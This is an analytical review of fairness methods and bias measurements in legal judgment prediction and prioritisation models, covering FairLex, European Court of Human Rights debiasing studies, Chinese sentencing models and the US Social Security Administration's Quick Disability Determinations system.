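**Group distributionally robust optimisation**, or group DRO, gives more weight to groups with a higher loss. If L_g is the average loss for group g, then:

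L = Σ w_g × L_g, where w_g = (previous w_g × e^(L_g)) / (the same product summed over all groups)

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.6 and 0.9. After one step, the weights are about 43% and 57%. If the losses stay the same, the next step makes them 35% and 65%, so training puts more and more weight on the group with the higher loss.

**V-REx**, short for variance risk extrapolation, adds a penalty for differences between the groups' losses:

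L = average loss + λ × variance of (L_1, …, L_G)

The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily differences between the groups' losses are penalised. The model can reduce this penalty by performing worse on the group it handles better. For example, with losses of 0.6 and 0.9 and λ set to 10, the total is 0.75 + 10 × 0.0225, or 0.975. If both losses were 0.9, the total would be 0.9, so minimising the total would favour a model that was worse for one group and no better for the other.

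**Invariant risk minimisation**, or IRM, looks for patterns that work in the same way for every group. It adds a penalty P_g to each group's loss:

L = (1/G) × Σ (L_g + λ × P_g)

In its usual form, the penalty for a group is high if scaling the model's scores up or down would reduce that group's loss. When the penalty is close to zero for every group, no group would benefit from having its scores scaled separately.

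**Adversarial removal** tries to erase group information inside the model, whereas masking erases it from the text. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to guess the group from the main model's internal representation of the case. The main model learns to predict the label while making the adversary fail:

L = average loss − λ × adversary's loss

This can also remove useful information. If the attribute is area of law, for instance, a model that could no longer distinguish criminal cases from civil ones would probably predict both badly.

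### Mixed results

The table shows the scores for two of the Swiss attributes and how many of the ten attributes across all four datasets each method helped with. A method "helped" with an attribute if the lowest-scoring group did better than with ordinary training.

| Method | Languages: average | Languages: worst group | Areas of law: average | Areas of law: worst group | Attributes helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
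| Ordinary training | 67.8 | 65.0 | 69.4 | 56.9 | – |
| Balanced sampling | 66.4 | 61.7 | 67.1 | 55.5 | 4 |
| Group DRO | 70.5 | 69.9 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 4 |
| V-REx | 67.2 | 62.4 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 3 |
| IRM | 68.3 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 55.8 | 3 |
| Adversarial removal | 62.6 | 59.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 | 1 |

Group DRO raised the worst score among the Swiss languages from 65.0 to 69.9, cut the disparity from 2.1 to 0.6, and raised the average. Balanced sampling alone lowered the worst score, so group DRO's changing weights probably caused the improvement.

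The same method failed when the groups were areas of law. The disparity fell from 9.6 to 5.6, but the worst score also fell, from 56.9 to 52.6, and the average dropped by almost 12 points. The disparity shrank mainly because the model got worse at the areas it had handled well.

Adversarial removal gave an even more misleading result on the US data. When the attribute was the direction of the decision, it halved the disparity from 1.6 to 0.8 but cut the average score from 78.1 to 41.0. A court that looked only at disparity would choose the much worse model, so it needs to see each group's score as well.

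The worst score rose in only 15 of the 50 combinations of method and attribute. All five methods raised it for European respondent states, but none raised it for Swiss regions, Swiss areas of law, or either of the Chinese attributes. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, because the scores were published as averages of five training runs, without any measure of how much the runs varied.

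Chalkidis and colleagues concluded that no method consistently reduced the gaps. They point out that these methods had worked in controlled experiments, whereas in real legal data the groups and labels are unbalanced and change over time. This is a plausible explanation, but they did not test which of these conditions caused the failures.

The FairLex models were also very small. In tests outside law, *STaR-DRO* (2026) found that standard group DRO reduced the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model, and that a newer version cut the average loss per group by a further 34.4%. Nobody seems to have repeated the FairLex comparison with models of that size, though researchers have tried other debiasing methods on the European data, as in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026).

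### Large language models on the European cases

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tested eight large language models on 1,000 of the European cases. They did not train the models on this task, but simply asked them to list the articles that the state had violated. The last row gives FairLex's own model, with ordinary training, for comparison:

| Model | Average over state groups | Worst state group | Disparity by state | Disparity by gender | Disparity by age |
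|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2 | 53.8 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude 4 | 58.6 | 49.6 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.8 | 48.1 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 52.6 | 42.0 | 10.6 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.0 | 39.8 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| LLaMA 8B | 24.8 | 22.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA 3B | 14.2 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA 1B | 12.3 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| FairLex model | 53.2 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 5.9 |

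Much larger models did not close the gap between states. With two groups of states, the gap is twice the disparity, so the first five models' disparities of 5.6 to 10.6 mean gaps of about 11 to 21 points. The gender gaps were small, at most about 5 points. Mekky and colleagues emphasise the differences between states, but the disparity by age was larger in three of the first five models.

The LLaMA models have low disparities because they do badly on every group. This makes them seem the fairest, and they rank far above the other models on *HALF*'s legal fairness score. GPT-4.1's score for its worst group of states is more than twice LLaMA 8B's average. LLaMA 1B's disparity by state is roughly 20% of its average score, about the same proportion as o4-mini's.

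Mekky and colleagues suggest that better legal reasoning may make models more sensitive to demographic attributes. This test can't show that, because it compares accuracy on different cases from each group and never changes an attribute within a case. Accuracy may differ between groups because cases against some states are harder.

The gender results also need some caution because many cases had no recorded gender, and the team used o4-mini, one of the models under test, to infer it from the judgment. A manual check of 50 cases found no obvious pattern of mistakes. The team also discarded invalid answers, such as articles outside the permitted list, although a court using the model would have to handle them. Because the judgments are public and several years old, they may be in some models' training data.

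### Gender and region in Chinese sentencing

The gender and region data for the Chinese cases came from *Equality before the Law* by Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021). They wanted to know whether courts in different regions would give the same offender the same sentence. Since they couldn't ask judges everywhere to decide the same cases, they trained a separate model, or "virtual judge", on past cases from each of seven regions. They then gave all seven models the same test cases and measured how much the predicted sentences differed.

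For each case x, the disagreement between K virtual judges is:

S(x) = √[ (1/K) × Σ (F_k(x) − F̄(x))² ]

F_k(x) is the sentence that judge k predicts, after subtracting the average of the real sentences and dividing by their standard deviation. F̄(x) is the average of these predictions. The inconsistency score is the average of S(x) over all test cases, and zero means complete agreement.

For theft, the score was 0.376 between regions and 0.220 between a model trained on men's cases and one trained on women's. The gender score was lower than the regional score for all nine crimes studied, and Wang and colleagues concluded that gender made much less difference than region. They also found that sentences were generally more consistent for serious crimes. *FairLex* misreports both findings, saying that the study found severe gaps by gender and that these were worse for more serious crimes.

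Even the original comparison is not quite fair, because it uses seven regional models but only two gender models. When Wang and colleagues trained models on identical theft cases with identical sentences, the score should have been zero, but random differences in training produced scores of 0.200 with two models and 0.325 with seven. The actual gender score for theft is therefore only 0.020 above the two-model baseline, and the regional score is 0.051 above the seven-model baseline.

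The evidence for regional differences is stronger for some other crimes. For traffic offences, the score was 0.553 between regions but 0.127 between random groups of cases from a single region. There is no similar check for gender, so it is hard to tell whether the gender scores reflect more than chance.

The team also tried to make the regional models agree. In one approach, they trained a shared text encoder, the part of the model that turns words into numbers, on all regions together. For theft, this cut the main model's inconsistency from 0.376 to 0.056 and its average error from 6.7 months to 5.2. The models then differed only in their final layer, so some of the extra agreement was automatic. Adding an adversary trained to predict the region cut inconsistency to 0.128 but raised the error to 7.4 months. In every comparison they ran, adversarial training produced less accurate predictions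 than ordinary training.

### Accuracy gaps and bias in the same models

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured both unequal accuracy and bias, again with Chinese criminal cases. They started from 1,100 judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender, wealth or household registration, to produce 177,100 versions. They left out cases where the detail was legally relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) calls *LLMs on Trial* the first large-scale benchmark of judicial fairness for language models.

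Of the 15 models in the main test, 14 showed systematic bias in sentencing, and 14 showed systematic differences in accuracy. When these factors had a significant effect, the models were generally more lenient towards female defendants and tended to be harsher towards people with rural household registration. Both patterns match earlier research on human judges.

The more biased models also had more unequal accuracy across groups, so the accuracy gaps that FairLex measures may give some warning of bias. The more accurate models were also more biased. Hu and colleagues suggest that models pick up the courts' biases as they learn to predict real sentences. Bias may also be harder to detect in less accurate models because their answers are more erratic. The average error was about 65 months, so none of the models was close to usable.

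In the United States, *From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, 2026) also tested how a model responds to changes in a case. Rosen and Culotta trained the model on 2,533 criminal cases from one city to predict what would happen at the next hearing, such as a guilty plea or a decision on bail. Its predictions changed most when they altered the number of earlier cases against the defendant, and less when they altered the defendant's race. But if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue, the number of earlier cases is partly a proxy for race. Changing race alone would then miss the influence race has through earlier cases.

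## Debiasing experiments on European Court of Human Rights cases

Most of the methods in FairLex change how much each group counts during training. Another approach is to find the signals a model relies on and stop it from using those that relate more to the group or the paperwork than to the merits of the case. Three studies tried versions of this on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, all for legal judgment prediction rather than prioritisation.

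### Signals with no legal meaning

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that models had learned from incidental differences in formatting. In one dataset, 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were labelled "no violation" although the Court had rejected them as inadmissible, on formal or procedural grounds. Nearly all of these began with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In other cases this information is in a separate section, which the dataset leaves out.

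The models had learned the difference. When the team inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case where the Court had found a violation, the prediction flipped. Paragraph numbers also revealed the outcome, because they were lower in inadmissible cases. When the team removed the numbers from the test cases, the model's macro-F1 fell from 81.2 to 51.2, not much better than guessing. A court could not use such a model to sort new applications, because they contain neither clue.

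To find more of these signals, the team trained simple decision trees to predict the outcome from the words in the facts. They listed the words the trees used, removed them and trained again. An expert on the Court marked the words that had no legal bearing on the outcome. The team then used adversarial removal to stop the main model from relying on those words, the length of the text and the identity of the state. They call this deconfounding, after the statistical term "confounder". A confounder here is something that influences both the text and the outcome and so creates a misleading link between them.

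The measure of success was the share of the model's most relied-upon paragraphs that an expert had marked as relevant. In predicting which articles of the Convention the state had violated, debiasing raised this share from 40.1% to 46.0%, compared with 36.7% for paragraphs chosen at random. Macro-F1 hardly changed, at 58.8 before and 58.1 after. The improvement is small, and the comparison used only 50 cases.

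The state's identity is the signal most relevant to discrimination, since it is often a proxy for the applicant's nationality. Removing it may also remove legitimate information, because some kinds of complaint, such as prison overcrowding, are typical of particular states. Santosh and colleagues did not compare the model's accuracy across states afterwards, so their results can't show whether the model became fairer.

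### Five methods and hardly any gap to close

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis did make that comparison in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023). They used 4,500 cases in which the Court had found a violation of exactly one of five articles, and the model had to predict which one. They compared cases against Eastern European states, which made up about 80% of the training data, with cases against all other states.

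Three of their five methods work only if each case's group is known. The first repeats cases from the smaller group until both groups are equally common for each article. The second is group DRO, which FairLex also tested. The third substitutes neutral words for those that reveal the group. The team could not use the third method on the Court's cases because the places and organisations named throughout the text reveal the state.

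The other two methods don't need group labels. They penalise overconfidence, on the theory that a model that makes very confident predictions has probably found a shortcut. Spectral decoupling penalises extreme scores. Debiased focal loss trains a second classifier to predict whether the main model will be right, and penalises the main model when its success is easy to predict. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models were more accurate on European Court cases but tended to be overconfident.

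| Method | Eastern European states (macro-F1) | Other states (macro-F1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.1 | 83.3 | 0.2 |
| Balancing the groups | 83.5 | 81.8 | 1.7 |
| Group DRO | 83.6 | 80.6 | 3.0 |
| Spectral decoupling | 84.2 | 87.1 | 2.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 84.1 | 83.6 | 0.5 |

(For balancing, the paper gives the gap as 2.5 points, but the two scores differ by 1.7.)

All four methods widened the gap, but not always harmfully. Spectral decoupling improved the scores of both groups, one more than the other. Balancing and group DRO did worse on cases against other states, even though they had repeated those cases to even up the numbers. Chance could explain much of this, because each figure averages only three training runs, and with these methods the scores for other states had standard deviations of 2.0 to 4.2 points.

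The gap of 0.2 under ordinary training is much smaller than the gap of about 17 to 21 points that FairLex found between similar groups of states at the same court. The two studies used different models and different cases, as Brandl and colleagues left out every case without a violation. The small gap therefore fits the suggestion that the FairLex gap came mainly from the mix of outcomes in each group. Because the gap was already small, this experiment couldn't show whether the methods can close a large one.

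The team did create a large bias in another dataset, where the model had to predict people's medical professions from short biographies. They removed certain combinations of gender and profession from the training data, including every male nurse and every female surgeon. The model then scored 0 on male nurses with ordinary training, with Group DRO and with the two penalties on overconfidence. Replacing names and gendered words raised the score to 61.5. But on the original biographies, the same replacement widened the gap between men and women from 2.0 points to 4.2. Hiding the group seems to help most when the model would otherwise rely on it heavily.

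Debiased focal loss made the state group harder to identify from the model's internal representation, but it did not shrink the gap between the groups on the Court's cases either. The team trained a separate classifier to identify the group from that representation, and debiased focal loss cut its accuracy from 75.0% to 63.0%.

### Warmth and competence

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), by El Kacemi and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam, tried a method that doesn't require a list of groups. It draws on the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology that people judge social groups mainly on warmth (how trustworthy and well-meaning they seem) and competence (how capable they seem). Many marginalised groups are stereotyped as warm but incompetent, or as competent but cold.

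Language models learn these associations from their training text. A developer who removes stereotypes one group at a time has to know which groups to look for, and the Court's cases involve many. Working on warmth and competence directly might reduce bias against all of them at once.

El Kacemi and colleagues used 11,000 cases and trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict violations of ten articles. They describe their labels as alleged violations, but their version of the data records the violations that the Court found. Santosh, Perez San Blas and colleagues (2023) explain the difference between the two versions in *Leveraging Task Dependency and Contrastive Learning for Case Outcome Classification*.

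The team took 38 pairs of opposites, half about warmth, such as "honest" and "deceptive", and half about competence, such as "skilled" and "unskilled". They then added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × stereotype loss

stereotype loss = average over pairs of max(0, cos(h(w⁺), h(w⁻)) + 0.5)

Here h(w⁺) and h(w⁻) are the lists of numbers that represent the two words of a pair in the model, and cos measures their similarity, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. If the cosine for "honest" and "deceptive" is 0.6, the pair adds a penalty of 1.1. The penalty falls to zero only when the cosine is −0.5 or lower, so training pushes the two representations apart. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to predicting the outcome.

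This formula has no term for social groups. It trains the model to separate "honest" from "deceptive" more sharply, but doesn't stop it from associating Roma applicants, for example, with either label. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and it may be the simplest reason to doubt that the method would work.

### Controls and repeated runs

Any extra penalty changes a model, so the team had to check whether the results depended on warmth and competence. In the first control, they kept the same words but paired them at random, so the pairs were no longer opposites. If the method worked because of the theory behind it, this version should have had no effect.

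The second control used conventional word-pair debiasing, which targets the groups themselves. For gender, the team used 19 pairs such as "man" and "woman". Ethnic groups have no natural opposites, so the team paired 16 minority terms with words like "citizen" and "resident", a pairing they admit is artificial.

They trained every version five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. The stereotype penalty raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points in the first run but lowered it in the other four, so if they had stopped after one run, they would have reported that debiasing made the model more accurate.

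The researchers measured fairness using the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between groups in how often the model predicted a violation. They calculated it for each of the seven articles with enough violations in the test data, then averaged the results. Before the experiment, they decided that only a reduction of at least 0.05, or five percentage points, would count as a practical improvement.

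| | Before | With warmth and competence pairs | Before | With shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in prediction rates, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Gap in prediction rates, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Macro-F1 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 65.7 |
| Change in predicted probability when only the top 5% of words remain | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.123 | 0.162 |

Neither gap came close to the target, and the changes mean little. The two "before" columns describe the same kind of model, trained separately with the same five seeds and no extra penalty, yet their gender gaps differ by 0.0083, more than the 0.0065 by which the penalty changed the gap.

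The equalised odds difference did not improve consistently either. It fell from 0.216 to 0.193 for gender but rose from 0.185 to 0.203 for ethnicity. No value of λ reduced the average gap in prediction rates for either characteristic. Word-pair debiasing also left both gaps almost unchanged, even for gender, which has obvious word pairs for the method to use.

### Explanations that became less faithful

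The last row of the table concerns explanations. Software can score each word in a case by its estimated contribution to the prediction, and an auditor might read the highest-scoring words as the model's reasons. An explanation is faithful if those words drove the prediction. An unfaithful explanation can still look convincing, for example if it highlights a sensible passage about prison conditions when the model relied on something else.

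Sufficiency is one way to test whether the highest-scoring words explain a prediction. The team kept only those words, masked the rest, and measured how far the predicted probability of a violation moved. A smaller change is better, because words that explain a prediction well should be enough to nearly reproduce it. When the team kept the top 5% of words, the probability moved by an average of about 13 percentage points before debiasing and 17 after, so these words explained the model's predictions less well after debiasing.

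The change grew in all five runs, whether the team kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the words. If the penalty had no effect, five runs would all move in the same direction about one time in 16, so the direction alone is weak evidence. But the increase was large compared with the variation between runs, and it also appeared with a second method of scoring words. Shuffled pairs had nearly the same effect, so the increase came from the added penalty, not from warmth and competence.

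There are still reasons for caution about the size of the effect. A text with 95% of its words masked is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's predictions may be erratic. The main scoring method also used only 128 altered versions of each text, which could contain up to 512 words or parts of words, so the individual scores are rough. Before debiasing, sufficiency was almost the same with 1% of the words kept (0.129) as with 10% (0.128), which is odd if the scores rank words by importance. The effect was also less reliable in other models. It appeared in two of three runs with RoBERTa, but was almost absent on average with the general-purpose version of BERT.

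An auditor who looked only at the model's explanations would have seen a clear change after debiasing and might have concluded that its treatment of groups had changed, although the measured gaps had hardly moved. Auditors are probably more tempted to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a model is fair because its explanations are clear and faithful. A faithful explanation of a biased model accurately describes its bias, but this helps only if the auditor recognises the bias in the highlighted words, which is hard when the model relies on proxies.

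Brandl and colleagues had also concluded that fairness and explanation quality were independent. In their experiments on the Court's cases, sufficiency hardly changed under any of the fairness methods. However, they scored every model's explanations with a separate, larger model. That tests whether the highlighted text is enough for another model to predict the outcome, which does not quite show why the first model made its prediction.

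Neither study shows what happens to explanations when a model for this court's cases becomes fairer, because none of the methods clearly improved fairness. El Kacemi and colleagues leave this question for future work. Their result shows that explanations can change without fairness changing, but not that the two are unrelated in general.

### Who was in the "protected" group?

The gender gaps almost certainly don't measure discrimination, which makes the failure to reduce them less informative. The team put a case in the protected group if its text contained any of 40 gendered words, including "he", "him" and "man" as well as "she", "her" and "woman". Of the 1,000 test cases, 931 contained at least one of the 40. The test therefore compared cases that mention a man or a woman with the 69 that mention neither, rather than comparing women with men.

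The 69 probably include many applications from companies, as well as short judgments about several applicants at once, and such cases raise different issues. A company can't be tortured, for example, so a good model should predict fewer violations of Article 3, which prohibits torture, in cases brought by companies. In the one run with detailed results, the gender gap for Article 3 was 0.219. The largest gaps were for the right to a fair trial (0.318) and the protection of property (0.325), both of which companies often invoke. Removing these gaps could make the model worse without helping any women.

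The measure is also fragile because one side of the comparison has only 69 cases. If the model changed its prediction for an article in four of them, the gap for that article could move by more than 0.05, the full target improvement.

The ethnicity groups are better balanced, with 136 cases in one and 864 in the other, but their meaning is also unclear. The 23 keywords include "Roma", "Kurdish" and "refugee", but also "race", "minority", "Orthodox" and "Christian". The search would therefore count an applicant whose first name is Christian or a member of a country's religious majority, but miss a Roma applicant whose ethnicity the judgment never mentions. A stricter search, using software that recognises names of groups, found only 59 cases but gave the same overall result.

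Here too, the cases differ in legally important ways. The Court has long held that the right to a fair trial in Article 6 doesn't cover decisions on whether a foreigner may enter or stay in a country. Cases containing "asylum" or "refugee" should therefore lead to fewer findings under Article 6, which had the largest ethnicity gap, at 0.319.

The text given to the model may not have included the keywords. LegalBERT can process only 512 words or parts of words at a time, and about 80% of the training cases were longer, so the team gave it only the beginning and end of each long case. If the only mention of an applicant's ethnicity was in the middle, it could not have influenced the prediction directly.

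El Kacemi and colleagues recognise that keywords are a poor substitute for information about the applicants, and they warn that their result is not evidence that the model is unbiased. Nor are the remaining gaps evidence that it is biased.

### What a better test would need

The first requirement is to categorise cases by type of applicant. Chalkidis and colleagues began this in FairLex, where they identified the applicant as a man in 4,407 training cases and as a woman in 1,287. Companies and groups of applicants should have their own categories, and someone should check a sample by hand.

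The test should also compare applicants who made the same kind of complaint. Suppose 300 of 900 individuals and none of 100 companies complain of torture, and the model predicts a violation in half of the complaints. The gap in prediction rates is 16.7 percentage points, although the model has treated every torture complaint alike. The benchmark that supplied the cases also records which articles each applicant relied on, so researchers could calculate the gap for Article 3 using only the cases that raised it. When Santosh and colleagues measured accuracy in 2022, they similarly counted as negatives only cases in which the applicant had alleged a violation and the Court had found none.

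Even then, women and men might bring complaints of different strength. Changing only the applicant's gender in the text would avoid this problem. Mekky and colleagues did this with job applications but not with the Court's cases. When they altered details such as gender and ethnicity in otherwise identical résumés, the decision changed 9.1% of the time for Claude 4 and 37.0% for LLaMA 1B. A version for court cases would also need, for comparison, edits that should not affect the decision, such as replacing one woman's name with another's.

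Researchers should also show that the test can detect successful debiasing. They could plant a known bias in the training data, as Brandl and colleagues did with the biographies, and check that the measured gap grows. If a debiasing method then removed the planted bias but left the original gap, that gap would be more likely to reflect real differences between the cases. If the method couldn't remove even the planted bias, the method would be at fault.

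A court that wanted to rank new applications would need to run these tests on the applications themselves. The published facts are no substitute, because they are usually not final until the outcome is known (Santosh et al., 2023).

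## Fast-tracking disability claims in the United States

The Strasbourg and Swiss models were research projects that used facts a court had already written up. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that pays pensions and disability benefits, has ranked real applications nationwide since 2008. Its system, Quick Disability Determinations, moves claims to the front of the queue if staff will very probably approve them and medical evidence is readily available.

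The model is trained on an agency's decisions on benefit claims, not court judgments, so findings about it don't apply directly to courts. But it is a prioritisation model in routine use on about two million claims a year, and SSA paid outside researchers to investigate whether it was biased.

### How a claim gets onto the fast track

A person who is too ill or disabled to work can apply for a benefit based on past contributions or one based on low income. The low-income benefit also covers children. A Social Security Administration (SSA) field office checks the non-medical requirements, such as income, and sends the file to a state agency, where an examiner decides whether the applicant meets the federal definition of disability.

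The model scores each new application based on historical data from application forms that millions of people completed, according to the Social Security Administration's inventory of AI systems (2024). In *Amendments to the Quick Disability Determination Process* (2007), the rule that took the system nationwide, the agency said that the model considers factors such as medical history, treatment, and medical signs and findings, and does not necessarily look for particular conditions.

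A claim gets onto the fast track if its score reaches a threshold, which depends partly on how many claims SSA wants to select. Koudou and Dely (2022), in *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, report that the agency aimed to flag 3.8% of claims in fiscal year 2009 and raised the target in steps to 6.5% by 2015. Each increase brings in weaker claims. SSA expected this in 2007 and gave it as one reason for dropping a rule that required examiners to finish every flagged claim within 20 days.

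Location could also affect which claims are fast-tracked. The SSA Office of the Inspector General carried out an audit to identify cases with similar scores that might or might not have been fast-tracked, depending on which state's agency handled them. If states differ in both their cut-offs and their demographics, a group can be less likely to be selected even though the model gives its members the same scores as everyone else.

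The state agency assigns a flagged claim to an experienced examiner within one working day, whereas other claims may wait until someone is free. The examiner applies the usual definition of disability. If the examiner can't approve the claim in full, it returns to the ordinary process, so the fast track can speed up only approvals. The harm falls on people whose strong claims the model fails to flag.

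They can do little about it. SSA's rules say that choosing claims for the fast track is not an "initial determination", the kind of decision that a claimant can appeal. In 2007, someone also suggested letting experienced examiners add claims that the model had overlooked, and SSA refused. (A second fast track, Compassionate Allowances, also speeds up claims from people with the most severe disabilities.)

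### What a place on the fast track is worth

Koudou and Dely, who worked at SSA, compared flagged claims with the rest. These are their figures for fiscal year 2020:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 148,102 | 1,952,096 |
| Average processing time | 27 days | 113 days |
| Median processing time | 13 days | 100 days |
| Decided within 10 days | 45.5% | 1.2% |
| Took 31 days or more | 26.2% | 94.4% |

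The difference of 86 days overstates the fast track's effect, because the model is designed to pick claims that are easy to decide, and these would probably have taken less time than average anyway.

Disability claims took an average of about 107 days in 2020. If the flagged claims would otherwise have taken that long, and the state agencies would have done the same total amount of work, the fast track shortened the wait by 80 days for each flagged claimant and lengthened it by about 6 days for each of the others. A group that the model tends to miss is therefore disadvantaged mainly because its members don't get the 80-day reduction, rather than because other claims are decided first.

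The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), written by a task force of disability and technology experts, points out that disability benefits are an entitlement. Approving one person quickly therefore does not take a benefit away from another, whereas filling one of a fixed number of jobs leaves fewer for other applicants. The task force sees an equity problem when difficult claims are left waiting for months or years.

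Waits grew considerably after 2020. According to the task force, the average wait for a first decision rose from 110 days in 2017 to 231 in August 2024, while the number of pending claims more than doubled to 1.2 million. The trend has since reversed, and SSA says it has cut almost 45 days from the average since January 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. An ordinary claim probably still takes much longer than it did when Koudou and Dely made their comparison.

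Some applicants die before their claims are decided. Among adults who applied in fiscal year 2015 and eventually won benefits, 32.1% of those on the fast track died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others. This difference clearly shows that the model finds medically vulnerable people, as Koudou and Dely argue.

But the ordinary queue is so much bigger that it may contain almost as many dying people. There were about 2.08 million unflagged adult cases that year. If a third were approved, the 4.5% who died within a year of applying would number about 31,000. Even if all 124,910 flagged adults were approved, the 32.1% who died in that time would number about 40,000. Many of the 31,000 deaths may have been impossible to foresee from an application form, so this is not a count of the model's mistakes. Still, the high death rate on the fast track is little evidence of how many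 urgent claims the model fails to flag.

### Claims with thin medical records

The model identifies claims that are both strong and easy to prove. An applicant who has seen the same specialist for years can list diagnoses, tests and treatments on the form, while someone with the same illness but no health insurance may have little to list except symptoms.

During the 2007 consultation, four disability organisations pointed out that many people on low incomes struggle to get regular medical care, and asked the Social Security Administration to find a way for their claims to qualify for the fast track. The agency accepted that some disabled people lack records for financial reasons, and said it spends considerable time and money getting evidence for them, including paying for medical examinations. But it concluded that claims without the necessary evidence could not benefit from it, and left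 them in the ordinary process.

That answer is reasonable if the purpose is to clear easy files quickly, because an examiner can't approve a claim in ten days if the evidence doesn't exist yet. It is less satisfactory if the purpose is to help the most severely disabled people first, which is how SSA usually describes the system's purpose. The two purposes conflict whenever a very ill person has little evidence on file.

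The gaps in medical records are unlikely to be spread evenly across racial groups. The National Academy of Social Insurance cites an analysis of Black and Hispanic adults which found that those with disabilities were more likely to lack access to healthcare and to go without needed care. Speakers at a National Academies workshop on the records that SSA relies on discussed how hard the required documentation can be to obtain. The proceedings, *Health Disparities in the Medical Record and Disability Determinations* (2024), also note that a clinician's bias can affect the language used to describe a patient's condition. Even a full record can therefore make someone's illness look milder than it is.

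Disability is a protected characteristic, and a model that recognises cancer well but severe mental illness poorly also treats disabled people differently according to their type of disability. In 2007 the same four organisations asked SSA to include more mental impairments, and the agency said it would consider their concerns as it evaluated the model. According to the task force, medical experts have since cautioned that developers have produced fewer AI tools for mental health because mental health claims are complex to decide.

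### Race and past decisions

Any racial bias in past decisions could pass into the model's scores. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has studied racial differences in these decisions several times.

In 1992, GAO found differences in approval rates between Black and white claimants that factors related to the decision-making process could not completely explain. The differences arose largely at hearings before administrative law judges, the SSA officials who hear appeals after a state agency has refused a claim twice. GAO's *SSA Disability Decision Making* (2002) noted lower approval rates for African Americans at the state agencies too. By then SSA had done its own extensive study, but GAO could not draw conclusions from it because of weaknesses in the documented methods.

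GAO's *SSA Disability Decision Making* (2003) looked at hearings again, controlling for other factors that could affect a judge's decision. It found no significant difference by race among claimants with a lawyer, but Black claimants without one were less likely to win than comparable white claimants. GAO could not determine whether this came from discrimination or from differences between claimants that were missing from the data.

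Unequal approval rates are weak evidence of bias without controls for relevant differences between the groups. The legal test for disability takes account of age, education and work experience, so groups that differ in these respects can have different approval rates even if the examiner is impartial. The task force also cites research which found that disability rates and socio-economic conditions account for most of the geographic variation in how many people receive disability benefits. But controls can also hide unfairness. If Black claimants are less likely to have a lawyer or a complete medical file, a comparison that controls for those differences leaves out part of their disadvantage.

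GAO's best evidence concerns hearings, whereas the fast track deals with new applications. Its relevance depends on which decision the model learns from. If the label is the state agency's first decision, a claim the agency refused counts as weak even if a judge later approved it. The task force estimates that 48% of the initial refusals that people appeal end in approval. If the label is the final outcome, those claims count as approvals, but the model also learns from any racial bias at the hearings and from the habits of individual judges, whose approval rates have ranged from 10% to 90%.

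The final outcome also counts a good claim as a refusal if the claimant was turned down and didn't appeal. This would affect a group more if its members found it harder to get a lawyer or to manage without an income during the appeal.

SSA checks samples of state agencies' approvals and generally finds high accuracy, but its reviewers use the file the examiner put together. The task force points out that nobody knows whether bias affects how examiners build those files, for example when they decide whether to order a medical examination. A reviewer might agree with every decision without noticing that some people's files lacked evidence an examiner could have obtained.

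### The bias study

The Social Security Administration (SSA) hired the research company Abt Associates to look for unintended inequity in the fast track, as part of a federal programme on racial equity. The study ended in fiscal year 2023. It combined SSA's records with outside data and covered race, ethnicity, sex, age and medical condition, according to the agency's summary, *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project*.

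The outside data mattered because SSA has not collected information on race and ethnicity for many decades, and without that information it can't compare its treatment of Black and white claimants.

In the first phase, the researchers checked whether the model flagged some groups' claims more often than others'. The demographic parity difference is based on this comparison. In the second phase, they looked for explanations.

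The National Academy of Social Insurance reports that Black and Hispanic people were under-represented on the fast track, and that most fast-tracked claims involved cancer. Neither its account nor SSA's summary gives the size of the gaps. Abt could not establish whether the differences reflected bias.

According to Koudou and Dely's statistics, the model flagged 11.6% of children's claims and 6.3% of adults' in fiscal year 2020. This difference isn't necessarily unfair to adults, since the law defines disability differently for children, and the illnesses in children's claims may be easier to recognise from a form.

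SSA's summary attributes a stronger conclusion to Abt, that the fast track cannot be the source of the differences because it begins with the claimant's completed application. The model doesn't cause anyone to lack a doctor, but the agency chose to reward readily available evidence, and it chose the training data and the cut-off. Each of those choices can turn a difference between application forms into a difference in waiting time. Something similar can happen in medical scheduling, where a study by Samorani and colleagues, cited by the task force, found that state-of-the-art systems made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients.

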